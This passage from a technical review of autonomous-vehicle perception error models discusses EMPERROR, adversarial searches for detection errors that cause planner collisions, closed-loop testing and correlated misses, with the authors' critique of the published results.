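| Average share of route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The vehicle had a similar number of collisions with the network and with the detector, but it completed more of its routes with the network. The detector sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which interfered with the planner. The network cannot make that error because it produces boxes only for real objects.

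### Why these models leave out duplicates and shared errors

All three designs treat the objects in a frame one at a time. The probability of a whole list of boxes is then a product:

p(boxes | scene) = Π_j p(box_j | object_j)

Each factor produces one box or none, so a scene with ten objects can never yield the eleventh box that a duplicate would need. The usual way of preparing the training data also removes duplicates, since it pairs each real object with at most one detection and ignores the rest.

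The product also makes the errors of different objects independent, given the scene. A zone-based model can still add 5% to the distance of every car 30 to 40 metres ahead in every frame, because that is part of the zone's average error. It cannot reproduce an error that all cars share in one frame and not in the next, such as the error that occurs when braking tilts the camera, unless it receives the cause as an input. If it receives the tilt, for example, it can shift all objects together.

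Suppose a detector reports all eight cars in a parked row as rotated 15 degrees towards the lane in 10% of frames. A per-object error model can learn that each car has a 10% chance of appearing rotated. But it samples each car's error separately, so all eight appear rotated together with a probability of only 0.1⁸, or once in 100 million frames. A planner that stops only when the whole row seems to pull out would therefore pass a test that uses this model.

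*CoPEM* (2022), an error model for cooperative perception, includes more detail per object but still determines separately for each one whether it is reported and where.

### How EMPERROR generates a list of boxes

Hanselmann and colleagues designed EMPERROR to produce both kinds of error. It is a transformer, like the detectors it imitates, and generates the whole list of boxes together:

1. **Create the queries.** A small network turns each real object's state into a query. The model has room for 300 of these. Another 128 queries belong to no real object and can become false positives.
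2. **Exchange information.** Through attention, each query can take account of the other objects, and the model also uses a map of the road. An extra query can therefore use the position of the stopped car at 30 metres to place a copy at 24.
3. **Draw random numbers.** For each query, the model computes the averages and spreads of 32 latent variables, which are random numbers without a fixed meaning. Drawing new values gives a different set of errors for the same scene.
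4. **Produce the boxes.** A decoder turns the queries and their latent variables into boxes with class scores. The software drops those with a score below 0.2.

Errors can become correlated in two ways. The scene may determine them, for example if cars in a parking area always tend to be turned the same way, or the random numbers drawn for one query may affect other boxes through attention. The project page for EMPERROR shows error patterns that stay consistent over a sequence even though the model draws new random numbers at every time step, so much of the pattern must come from the scene.

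### What the model learns from

Each training example pairs a real detector's boxes with the true scene. Hanselmann and colleagues trained each detector on one part of the nuScenes training data and collected its errors on another part. Using separate parts matters because a detector makes fewer mistakes on images it has already seen.

EMPERROR is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, a second encoder also receives the boxes that the detector reported and computes a distribution q for the latent variables. The decoder has to reproduce those boxes from a sample of q. In use, the detector's boxes are not available, so the model has to draw from p, the distribution it computes from the scene alone. The training loss therefore has two parts:

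L = error in reproducing the detector's boxes + β × difference between q and p

with β = 0.01 after three epochs of warm-up.

Before the first part can be computed, each box must be matched to the query that should reproduce it. The targets are the detector's boxes, not the real objects. With one-to-one matching, as in DETR, a car that the detector reported at 24, 30 and 37 metres needs three queries, its own and two extra ones. The loss therefore rewards duplicates wherever the detector produced them, whereas training a detector with one-to-one matching penalises them.

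The second part of the loss measures the difference between q and p, and it affects how far a later search can go. The usual measure, the KL-divergence D_KL(q ‖ p), hardly penalises a p that is much too wide. If both are Gaussians with the same mean and p has ten times the standard deviation, the divergence is 1.8 per latent variable, compared with 47 in the reverse direction, D_KL(p ‖ q). Hanselmann and colleagues found that the usual measure can leave p so wide that a search finds implausible errors. They instead use the skew-geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gives both directions equal weight.

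### How closely it matches three detectors

Hanselmann and colleagues compare a PEM with its detector by plotting precision and the average errors against recall for both, then measuring the area between the two curves on each plot. An area of zero would be a perfect match. The table gives the best value that any per-object network reached on each measure, so one row can combine results from several networks.

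| Detector | Error model | Precision | Position | Heading | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Fixed Gaussian noise | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| | Best per-object network | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.204 |
| | EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| | EMPERROR without extra queries | 0.051 | 0.115 | 0.056 | 0.182 |
| BEVFormer | Best per-object network | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.061 | 0.145 |
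| | EMPERROR | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| StreamPETR | Best per-object network | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| | EMPERROR | 0.056 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.046 |

EMPERROR matches precision, position and velocity better for all three detectors, though the gains in precision and position are modest for StreamPETR. On DETR3D, nearly all of its lead in precision and position comes from the extra queries, and without them it does no better on these two measures than the best per-object networks. Doubling the number of extra queries to 256 brings almost no further change.

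The paper claims consistent improvements in all metrics, but heading is an exception. One per-object network matches BEVFormer's heading errors better than EMPERROR does, and another matches DETR3D's marginally better. Removing the extra queries also slightly improves EMPERROR's match to DETR3D's heading errors.

That seems to count against the paper, because parked cars turned in the same direction are its main example of a shared error. However, average heading error isn't a fair test of this, because it ignores which way each car is turned. The evidence that EMPERROR reproduces shared errors is visual. In one published scene, its boxes for a group of parked vehicles resemble those of DETR3D, while the per-object network's do not.

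The evidence for duplicates is somewhat better but also indirect. Precision counts a duplicate of a real car along its camera ray the same as a pedestrian who isn't there, so a model could match the precision curve by producing the right number of false boxes in the wrong places. The project page adds more pictures but doesn't count errors by type.

### Searching for errors that cause a collision

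Hanselmann and colleagues tested a planner that learned by imitating human drivers. The planner receives the boxes, a map, the vehicle's speed and a command such as "turn left", and it returns a path for the next 3 seconds. They trained a separate version on each detector's output.

The search starts with every latent variable at its average, which gives the model's most likely errors. It then changes the variables step by step to increase

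C = −(smallest distance between the planned path and the centre of a real object) + λ × ln p(latent variables)

The first term brings the path closer to another object, and the second, with λ = 0.1, favours likely errors. After each step, the software moves any variable more than κ standard deviations from its average back to that limit. It also checks whether the vehicle's box would overlap a real object's box at any point along the path. The search has 100 steps to find a collision. It makes up to five attempts per scene, each time leaving out the object it aimed at before.

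The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

| Input to the planner | DETR3D | BEVFormer | StreamPETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 3.40% | 3.20% | 3.40% |
| EMPERROR, most likely errors | 3.56% | 3.36% | 3.58% |
| EMPERROR, search with κ = 1 | 4.27% | 4.47% | 4.77% |
| EMPERROR, search with κ = 2 | 5.09% | 5.27% | 5.35% |
| EMPERROR, search with κ = 3 | 5.88% | 6.20% | 6.28% |

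According to its abstract, EMPERROR can raise the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. That figure is for BEVFormer, where the rate rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. The baseline is the error model's most likely output, not the real detector's output or perfect perception. Measured from the real detector's 3.20%, the increase would be 94%. The search found a collision in about 3 more scenes per 100, or about 170 more frames if each of the roughly 6,000 labelled validation frames counts as a scene.

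These results show that small changes to the boxes can make this planner choose a dangerous path, but they don't measure how often this would happen on the road, because the search looks for the worst case within its limits. The table has no row for the true objects or for random draws from EMPERROR, which would be closer to normal driving. Some of the roughly 3% collision rate at the start may come from the planner's own mistakes, as the results with PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner suggest.

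A third missing comparison is a search with a simpler error model. If a search using a per-object network found just as many collisions, duplicates and shared errors would hardly matter for this planner, and the simpler model would be enough to test it.

### What the planner and the open-loop test leave out

Hanselmann and colleagues call the planner a prototype. It has no tracker to reject a box that appears for a single frame, and no separate rule that brakes for an obstacle in the car's path. A production system may have both, but it may also have weaknesses that this planner lacks, such as swapped tracks that make a stopped car appear to be driving away.

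The test is also open loop, so the vehicle never drives the path. A single bad plan may do little harm if the next one corrects it. In the closed-loop simulation by Zhu and colleagues, the planner computes a new path every half second from the vehicle's current position. But an error that persists can spoil several plans in a row. Kaul and colleagues point out that replanning can compensate for errors, and that open-loop tests on recorded data cannot show whether it does. Running the planner in closed loop shows whether it recovers from a given error.

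Some of the collisions may happen only because the other road users follow their recorded paths and cannot react. According to the paper, the search mostly changes the vehicle's speed along its path, for example by causing sudden braking. A car behind then drives into the braking vehicle even if its driver would have had time to react. Counting rear-end collisions separately would show what share of the total they make up.

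### Three standard deviations can be very unlikely

The limit of three standard deviations applies separately to each of EMPERROR's almost 13,700 latent variables (32 for each of 428 queries). A single Gaussian variable stays within this limit 99.7% of the time, but the limit still allows combinations of values that are very unlikely to occur together.

If the search shifts all 32 variables of a single query by one standard deviation, each in the direction that does the most harm, the total shift is √32 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations. A random draw goes at least that far in that direction about once in 130 million times, even though each of the 32 values looks ordinary.

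The second term of C is meant to prevent such combinations, but it is weak. With λ = 0.1, bringing the path one metre closer to another object offsets the penalty for making the latent variables e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times less likely. Bringing it 1.6 metres closer offsets the penalty for the shift in the example.

This does not prove that the errors found were that unlikely. The search may have needed to change only a few variables, and many may have little effect on the boxes. The total shift would help to settle the question. It is

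D = √(Σ ((z − μ)/σ)²)

summed over all latent variables z, with averages μ and standard deviations σ. If the shortest shift that causes a collision has length D, and collisions occur everywhere beyond that point in the same direction, a random draw causes one with a probability of about Φ(−D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 0.13% for D = 3 and 0.003% for D = 4. A search that limited D instead of each variable would give collision rates that are much easier to interpret.

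Hanselmann and colleagues checked plausibility in another way, by comparing the errors in successful attacks with those DETR3D made on the same recordings. The attack errors had a similar or smaller median and spread. This rules out absurd boxes, such as a car 20 metres from where it should be, but an attack could still combine ordinary errors in an unusual way.

### Likely errors that a planner rarely meets

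In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) first adjusted a tracker and two planners until 100 random samples from a per-object error model caused no collision in any of five CARLA scenarios. This result makes a collision rate above 3% unlikely but doesn't rule out a lower one. They then searched for errors that would cause a collision.

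The search needs no access to the planner's internals. It first hides one road user at a time for the whole drive to see which ones matter, then finds the shortest gap in detection that still leads to a collision. Next, it makes random changes, such as filling part of the gap with slightly misplaced boxes. It keeps a change if the detection score rises and the vehicle still crashes.

In a left turn across traffic, the search caused a collision with one missed detection and 389 correct ones that were off by 6 centimetres on average. These detections had an NDS of 0.98, better than nearly all real output of the detector BEVFusion. Causing a collision was much harder when the car was following another in its lane, where the search had to hide 31% of the detections. The search also found that a series of small, gradually increasing position errors could mislead the tracker.

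These errors were also likely under the error model, with a log-likelihood in the top 5% of values for real recordings. But this likelihood is a probability density at one exact sequence of boxes. The probability of a crash is the integral of that density over all the sequences that cause one, and this region may be tiny. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the errors, the share that still caused a crash fell quickly, while the detection scores stayed high for longer. The harmful sequences are therefore fairly isolated.

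These harmful error sequences may still be common enough to matter. Sadeghi and colleagues say they cannot show whether the sequences' total probability is above or below a given safety limit. Their random changes hid or restored individual detections and moved boxes. A real detector's errors tend to persist, so a sequence that stops being harmful under random changes could still recur whenever the same scene does. The likelihood comes from a network that treats each object separately, so it would be far too low for an error shared by a whole row of cars.

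### From a harmful error to a failure rate

Estimating a failure rate takes sampling as well as search. If one run in 100,000 ends in a crash, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 10 million random runs. EMPERROR generates about 190 scenes a second on an older graphics card, so generating the errors alone would take 15 hours, and simulating the drives would take far longer.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, reduce the number of runs with importance sampling. The software draws harmful errors more often than they really occur, then gives each run a smaller weight to make up for it:

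P(crash) ≈ (1/N) × Σ [1 if run i crashes, otherwise 0] × p(errors_i)/q(errors_i)

Here p is the error model's probability and q is the probability used for sampling. The method adapts q to the situation as it learns which errors lead to failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy tested it on an automatic braking system with a camera-based obstacle detector, and report accurate failure probabilities from a practical number of simulations.

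Suppose a duplicate would normally appear in the lane in 1% of runs, but the software puts one there in 50%. Each run with a duplicate then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 25 of 1,000 runs crash, all of them with a duplicate, the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 runs to produce 25 crashes.

The estimate depends on the 1% probability assigned to the duplicate. If the real detector produces the duplicate in 3% of runs, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. A per-object model gives duplicates a probability of zero, so its estimate omits the crashes they cause, however many runs there are.

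### How much harm comes from duplicates and shared errors

The published results for EMPERROR combine all types of error, so the rise from 3.36% to 6.20% could come entirely from misplaced boxes or wrong speeds. The harmful scenes already contain the information needed to separate them. For each one, an engineer can undo one type of error and run the planner again:

- **Duplicates:** delete the extra boxes for objects that already have one.
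- **Shared errors:** calculate the average signed error of all objects in the frame, in heading or percentage distance, and subtract it from each box.
- **Individual errors:** give every matched box the frame's average error and nothing else.
- **Missed objects:** add the true boxes of objects that have none.

If the collision disappears in only one of these tests, that type of error was necessary for it. Often several types will be necessary, for example when a duplicate detection in the lane makes the vehicle swerve and a shared position error hides how little room there is beside it. Counting only single causes would miss those cases, so pairs of error types need testing too. This takes little work, since there are only roughly 140 to 170 additional collisions per detector.

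The same tests would be even more informative on collisions that occur with the real detector's boxes, because these do not depend on the error model. Each detector has around 200 such collisions, or 3.2% to 3.4% of about 6,000 frames. There are fewer separate events, because neighbouring frames show the same traffic.

### Checks before trusting an error model

Piazzoni and colleagues define a perception error model (PEM) as valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real sensors and detector. They acknowledge that checking this fully requires test drives, and that comparing the size and distribution of the modelled and real errors is easier but weaker. For duplicates and shared errors, that comparison must cover more than per-object averages. Each check below compares the model with the real detector on drives that neither was trained on.

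| Property | What to compare | What a mismatch means for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Number per frame by type and distance, at the planner's threshold | Too few or too many false obstacles in the lane |
| Shared errors | The constant error m and the frame's share of the variance r, for distance and heading | Whole rows of cars shift together too rarely or too often |
| Missed objects | How often two neighbours go missing in the same frame | The planner too seldom faces several gaps at once |
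| Persistence | How often a duplicate or a miss continues in the next frame | The tracker removes too many of the errors, or too few |
| Unusual scenes | All of the above at night, in rain and in dense traffic | The model applies daytime errors everywhere |

EMPERROR draws new random numbers at each time step, so errors that follow from the scene will persist, but those that depend on the random numbers will flicker. A tracker that waits for three boxes would then filter out duplicates that would get past it with the real detector. Keeping each object's latent variables partly the same from one frame to the next might fix this, and how much to keep can be estimated from the detector's recorded errors.

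The next step is to compare how the planner drives when given the model's errors and when given the real detector's output. It is better to compare paths scene by scene than to compare averages, because two inputs can give the same collision rate while causing collisions in different scenes. If the detector and the model each lead to 200 collisions and only 60 occur in the same frames, the model is a poor guide to which scenes are dangerous. EMPERROR's results are averages. With its most likely errors, the planner's collision rate is within 0.2 percentage points of the rate with the real detector, and its paths are about as far from the human driver's as they are with the detector. Sadeghi and colleagues compared paths scene by scene in the parked-car scenario. The vehicle's position differed by 0.4 metres on average between the detector and the per-object network, compared with 4.9 metres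 between the detector and the true objects.

Engineers should check an error found by a search against recordings, looking for frames in which the real detector made a similar mistake in a similar scene. If they find such frames, replaying the detector's boxes shows whether the planner fails on them too. If many hours of driving contain no similar mistake, the error may still be possible, but fixing the planner for it is less urgent than fixing failures that appear in the recordings.

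All these checks apply to one version of one detector. For example, retraining the detector with false boxes along the ray changes how many duplicates it reports and where, but an error model trained on the old version would still produce the old pattern of duplicates.

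## Running the planner on faulty detections in closed loop

Errors from EMPERROR raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85% in tests by Hanselmann and colleagues, but the vehicle never drove the planned paths, as it would in a closed-loop test. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes the closed loop that the British company Five used. The simulator moves the vehicle according to its latest plan, and a detector or an error model then produces boxes for the new scene. The next plan starts from the vehicle's new position, so it can correct the previous plan's mistake or add to it.

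### What replanning can absorb

Suppose a vehicle driving at 15 m/s brakes at 3.2 m/s² for a false car that vanishes after half a second, then accelerates at 1 m/s² back to its old speed. It ends up less than 2 metres behind where it would have been. If the false car lasts four times as long, or two seconds, the vehicle ends up about 27 metres behind, which is 16 times as far.

A small error can build up if every plan repeats it. Suppose the vehicle replans twice a second, and each plan adds 0.1 m/s of unwanted speed. Each plan would score as nearly perfect in an open-loop test, but if nothing corrects the speed, the vehicle is 2 m/s too fast after 10 seconds and has gained about 10 metres on the car ahead.

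Brief misses can also have lasting effects. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a vehicle following another on a highway and temporarily removed the car ahead from its detections. Gaps longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. These collisions happened after the car was detected again, because the controller treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less frequent, but the vehicle came within a metre of the car ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

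### Setting up the test

Each scene should contain a decision that the error could change. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses 155 routes in CARLA on which the vehicle has to brake for other road users but never has to steer around one, and tests each route with three versions of the traffic. A route follower steers without information about other road users, so the test isolates the effect of perception on braking. Finding dangerous swerves requires different scenes, such as a narrow street with a cyclist in the next lane.

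The first runs should use perfect detections, because some planners, such as Diffusion Planner, often fail even with them. For these runs, Zhu and colleagues included only true objects inside the cameras' views, which makes the comparison with a camera-based detector fairer than including everything nearby. They also counted a stall as a failure, so a planner could not score well by staying still.

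The evaluator then injects one type of error at a time, and afterwards combinations. False boxes need their own runs. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave PDM-Closed detections from a low-compute detector setting and a more thorough one. Switching between the two changed the planner's safety score at 45 moments. With the false boxes removed, the score changed at only 6, although both settings missed more than half of the objects in view. That test was open loop and all the false boxes stood still, so it doesn't show how often false boxes would cause a crash.

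Four measures cover most of what can go wrong:

- **Collisions** that the vehicle could have prevented.
- **Missed braking**, when the true scene requires braking and the vehicle doesn't brake.
- **Needless braking**, when the vehicle brakes hard or stops although the true scene doesn't require it.
- **The smallest gap** to another road user during the run.

*Check Your Blind Spots* counts preventable collisions, missed braking and needless hard braking. Because collisions are rare, the smallest gap between the car and other objects is also a useful measure. If an error doubles the collision rate from 1% to 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the harm from needless braking requires a following driver who reacts to it.

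### Injecting duplicates

To inject a same-ray duplicate of a real object at distance d from the camera, the software adds a box of the same class and size at distance k × d in the same direction. It recalculates the box's position in every frame, so the duplicate moves as the vehicle approaches. The software should add the box before the tracker runs, because the tracker may reject it or confuse it with the real object.

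| Setting | Values to start with | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing k | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.25 | Copies in front of and behind the object |
| Lifetime | One frame, 0.3 s, 1 s, the whole approach | Whether the tracker or replanning absorbs the copy |
| Presence during that time | Every frame, or half of them at random | Whether a flickering copy causes swapped tracks |
| Object copied | Stopped car in the lane, parked car at the kerb | Needless braking and needless steering |

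These values should later give way to the spacings and lifetimes counted in the detector's own recordings.

A useful control is a false box that starts in the same place as the duplicate but stays fixed on the road. If the vehicle reacts to both the same way, the geometry of the camera ray hardly matters, and a simpler test with false objects is enough. If the duplicate does more harm, its false motion is probably the reason.

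### Shared errors and their control

For a shared error in distance, the software draws one random number u per run and moves every car in the group from its true distance d_j to

d_j′ = d_j × (1 + u)

In the control runs, each car gets its own number u_j from the same distribution:

d_j′ = d_j × (1 + u_j)

Each car's errors have the same distribution, and so the same average, in both conditions. The conditions differ only in whether the errors are correlated across cars. This control is needed to test whether the correlation itself does harm, because comparing shared errors with perfect detections shows only that errors do harm.

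Correlation can even reduce harm. Suppose each of eight parked cars appears either 10% too near or 10% too far, with equal probability. The table shows how often a vehicle would stop needlessly under two planning rules.

| The planner stops if | Shared error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight cars appears too near | 50% | 99.6% |
| All eight cars appear too near | 50% | 0.4% |

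Shared errors affect a planner less than independent ones if it reacts to the single most threatening object. Independent errors have almost no effect on a planner that reacts only when a whole row of objects seems to move. Most planners do some of both, so the effect of either kind of error is hard to predict without running the test.

For a fair comparison, the shared and independent errors must match in direction and duration as well as average size. If the shared error always moves cars nearer while the independent errors move them in both directions, the test compares a bias with noise. If the shared error lasts two seconds while the independent errors change every frame, the tracker smooths out only the independent ones.

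*Shift & Drift* (2026) tests the effect of error duration separately, but it perturbs the planner's acceleration and steering commands instead of its detections. It adds either noise drawn afresh at each step or a drift whose correlation fades over about half a second. The same comparison would work for detections, alongside the one between shared and independent errors.

The runs with shared errors and the runs with independent errors should use the same scenes and traffic. Suppose that, of 400 scenes, 26 end in a collision only with shared errors and 10 only with independent errors. If correlation made no difference and the scenes were independent of each other, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

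### Six types of error at one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations in which an autonomous vehicle crosses a one-way street without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. The vehicle's controller predicts when the crossing will be free, selects the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the vehicle's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap.

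The researchers injected errors, which they call hallucinations, into 9,661 of the runs and none into the other 8,695. They varied the probability of an error from 1% to 50% and made errors either intermittent or permanent. The table compares each type of error with the runs without injected errors. The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

| Error | What the controller received | Collision odds, relative to baseline | 95% interval | Change in smallest gap |
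|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | One car missing | 5.20 | About 3.9–6.9 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | Nothing from part of the view | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | All cars rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | −1.72 m |
| False vehicle | A car that does not exist | 2.23 | About 1.6–3.2 | −1.60 m |
| Delay | Positions about 0.3 or 0.6 s old | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | −1.11 m |
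| Linear drift | All distances wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | −1.52 m |

The intervals marked "about" are estimates from the odds and the number of runs. The vehicle collided in roughly 1.3% of baseline runs, so odds 2.23 times as high correspond to a collision rate of about 2.8%. The simulator added ordinary sensor errors to all runs, so perception was imperfect even in the baseline.

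The odds of a collision also depended on how often the errors occurred. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% had no clear effect on collisions, while at 50% the odds were 8.53 times the baseline. Each row of the table averages over all five probabilities, so a detector that falsely detects cars less often could have a much smaller effect than the table shows.

The changes in the smallest gap are harder to trust than the collision odds. The smallest gap averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs. It shrank by 1.62 metres with a 1% error probability and by 1.77 metres with 50%. If the injected errors were the main cause, it should have shrunk much more at 50% than at 1%. Perhaps the runs with injection also differed from the baseline in some other way, such as the simulator's timing.

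It is not certain **why false vehicles led to collisions**. Nascimento and colleagues explain that the controller reacts to something that isn't there and may make a dangerous manoeuvre, but they did not test how this happens. One possibility is that a false vehicle makes the controller choose a narrower gap and cross closer to a real car. Suppose the crossing will be free between 10 and 16 seconds from now. The controller aims for the middle, at 13 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds on either side. If a false car seems due at 12 seconds, the nearest gap runs from 10 to 12 seconds, so the controller aims for 11 seconds and crosses only 1 second after a real car. Logging the chosen gap in each run would show how often this occurs, but this would require new simulations because the researchers did not save the random seeds.

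The effect also depended strongly on which car the error involved. With missed and false vehicles combined, errors tied to the first crossing car raised the collision odds to 6.09 times the baseline, and errors tied to the second raised them to 5.00 times. Errors tied to the third lowered the odds to 0.24 times the baseline.

The false vehicles do not closely resemble same-ray duplicates. A duplicate of a crossing car lies on the line from the camera through that car, so it would usually appear beside the crossing street, where a planner with a map might ignore it.

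**Linear and angular drift are shared errors**, since each moves all the cars together. For linear drift, the software drew u between −1 and 1 once per run and changed every car's distance to the intersection by that proportion. The average error was 50%, far larger than a normal camera tilt would cause, but the study found no clear rise in collisions. That may be because cars appeared too near in some runs and too far in others, and because the error shrank to zero as a car reached the intersection. There were also fewer than 500 runs, too few to rule out a doubling of the odds of a collision.

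Angular drift had a clear effect only when the rotation was to the right. A rotation of 10 degrees raised the odds to 4.14 times the baseline, and one of 25 degrees raised them to 7.23 times. A rotation of 5 degrees had no clear effect in either direction, although it is ten times the camera tilt that shifts a car's estimated distance from 30 to 36 metres. All the crossing traffic came from the left, so the difference between directions may be specific to this intersection.

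The study had no control with independent errors, so it cannot show whether moving all the cars together made the outcome worse. A suitable control would rotate each car by its own angle, drawn from the same eight values.

The simulated vehicle was also much simpler than a real one. It received true positions with added errors instead of running a camera detector, and its controller followed one rule for choosing gaps at one intersection. A real vehicle's planner can compare several paths, and its tracker might remove brief errors before they reach the planner. Nascimento and colleagues limit their numerical results to this scenario and controller. A run could also end with the vehicle waiting indefinitely, but they leave the rate of unsuccessful crossings to future work, so it is unknown how often the errors caused needless stops.

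### Earlier experiments

In their 2021 experiments, Sadeghi and colleagues replaced a lidar detector with a small network. On one CARLA route, the real detector reported a false object with one corner in the vehicle's lane, and the vehicle stopped needlessly. CARLA's standard planner brakes only if the centre of another vehicle is in the lane. The researchers had changed it to brake for a corner as well, which helps the vehicle avoid others that stick out into its lane but can also make it brake for more false boxes.

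The same rule could make a vehicle stop for a copy of a parked car. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a parked car 1.9 metres wide is clear of the lane if its centre is 3 metres to the side of the lane's centre. A copy at 80% of the distance is only 2.4 metres to the side, so its near edge extends 0.3 metres into the lane. The modified planner would brake for the copy, while the standard one would drive on.

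These experiments also show why different types of error need to be tested in combination. In the parked-car scenario, the vehicle reached only 52% of full braking with missed detections alone, and less with position and velocity noise alone. The network, which combined missed detections with position errors, reproduced the full braking seen with the real detector. The comparison is imperfect because the model with only missed detections missed many more objects than the real detector did.

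In 2023, Sadeghi and colleagues found a stronger interaction between error types when they searched for errors that would cause a collision. In an overtaking scenario, the search's first result using only missed detections needed 63 of them to cause a collision. When the search added position errors averaging 21 centimetres, two missed detections were enough. A planner that passes separate tests for each type of error can therefore fail when the errors occur together.

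The search injected no false boxes, so it provides no evidence about duplicates. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, but the researchers saw little difference from a full simulation because their scenarios involved little interaction.

### When the planner receives features instead of boxes

An end-to-end driving model combines perception and planning in one network. Its planner can use the network's internal features directly, and the boxes may be only an extra output. Deleting a duplicate box may therefore not change the plan, because the features that produced the duplicate would still reach the planner.

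The usual scores don't show whether duplicate detections affect planning. *DriveMamba* (2026), for example, reports mAP and NDS for detection, and collision rate and distance from the recorded path for planning. Better scores on both tasks don't show that fewer duplicates led to better plans. *DriveMamba* also notes that earlier evaluations drew obstacles on a grid with 0.5-metre cells, so their collision rates could include collisions where the real boxes did not touch.

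Disturbing the inputs comes closer to a causal test. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds disturbances such as snow to recorded data and adapts the models while they are in use. In snow, adaptation cut the average collision rate of the model ST-P3 from 6.58% to 3.43%. For UniAD, another end-to-end model, the average rate fell from 0.97% to 0.84%, but the rate within the first second of the plan rose from 0.38% to 0.48%. The test measures how the whole model responds to snow, which can cause misses, duplicates and wrong distances at once.

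The study also introduces errors into the vehicle's estimate of its own position and heading. These resemble a shared error, because a model that uses this estimate to align earlier frames can misplace everything it retains from them in the same direction. When the position errors were severe, feedback about the vehicle's motion improved the planned paths less.

To isolate the effect of duplicates, an engineer has to change the model's internal representations. If the model uses one query per object, the engineer can remove a duplicate's query and compare the plans before and after, or add a duplicate's query to a scene that has no duplicates. The added query should come from a real duplicate in a similar frame, since the model might react to an artificial query only because it is unlike anything in the training data. A model that plans from a BEV grid has no separate query to remove, and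 changing the grid cells around a duplicate may also alter how the model represents real objects nearby.

Tilting all the images injects a shared error by moving every object together. The control, in which each object has its own error, is harder to produce because each object must be moved separately while the images stay realistic. If the model uses object queries, the software can instead shift the queries' stored positions, by a common offset in one run and by separate offsets of the same average size in another. The image features would still contain information about the original positions, so the engineer should first check that the shifts change the predicted boxes as intended.

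## Estimating how often errors coincide, and what a second sensor adds

Closed-loop tests show which combinations of errors cause a crash, but the crash rate also depends on how often those combinations occur. Multiplying the rates of the individual errors can greatly underestimate that frequency.

Suppose a detector misses each of three cars in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, it misses all three at once in 0.01³ of frames, or one in a million. At ten frames a second, that is about once every 28 hours of driving with three cars in view.

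Now suppose that low sun dazzles the camera in 1% of frames, and that the detector misses each car half the time in those frames. For the overall miss rate to stay at 1%, the rate in all other frames must be about 0.5%. Then

P(all three missed) ≈ 0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.00125

or once in 800 frames. That is 1,250 times as often, with the same miss rate for every car.

In this example, the correlation between the misses of any two cars is about 0.25, which is also the share of the variance due to the frame. This correlation doesn't determine how often the detector misses all three cars. If a fault instead blanked the whole image in 0.25% of frames, and independent misses made up the rest of each car's 1% miss rate, the correlation would be the same, but the detector would miss all three cars in about one frame in 400. Counting triple misses directly is safer than calculating their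 frequency from pairs.

### Misses that continue from frame to frame

The same problem arises over time. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, analyse a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. It uses the lidar detector PointPillars at ten frames a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulation showed that the shortest interruption of braking that can cause a crash is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The detector must therefore miss the car at least 14 times during an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. (The five frames apply only to this vehicle, whose hardest braking is a feeble 2.86 m/s².)

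In uncrowded scenes, PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames. The table shows how often 14 misses would occur at that rate under three assumptions about how the misses are spread.

| Pattern of misses | Approaches with at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 5.2% of cars missed in every frame, the rest never | 1 in 19 |
| Exactly 14 misses in some approaches, none in the others | 1 in 5 |

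A per-frame miss rate alone therefore can't determine a crash rate. In this case, the possible crash rates span a factor of more than 300,000.

A detector that misses neighbouring cars together does not necessarily keep missing them for long. If low sun lasts for 14 frames and the detector has an independent 50% chance of missing a given car in each frame, it misses that car in all 14 with a probability of 0.01 × 0.5¹⁴, or about 6 in 10 million. If the chance of a miss is 50% in the first frame but each miss then has a 90% chance of continuing into the next, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9¹³, or about 1 in 800. Dependence between cars and dependence between frames therefore need separate measurements.

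### From perception errors to crash rates

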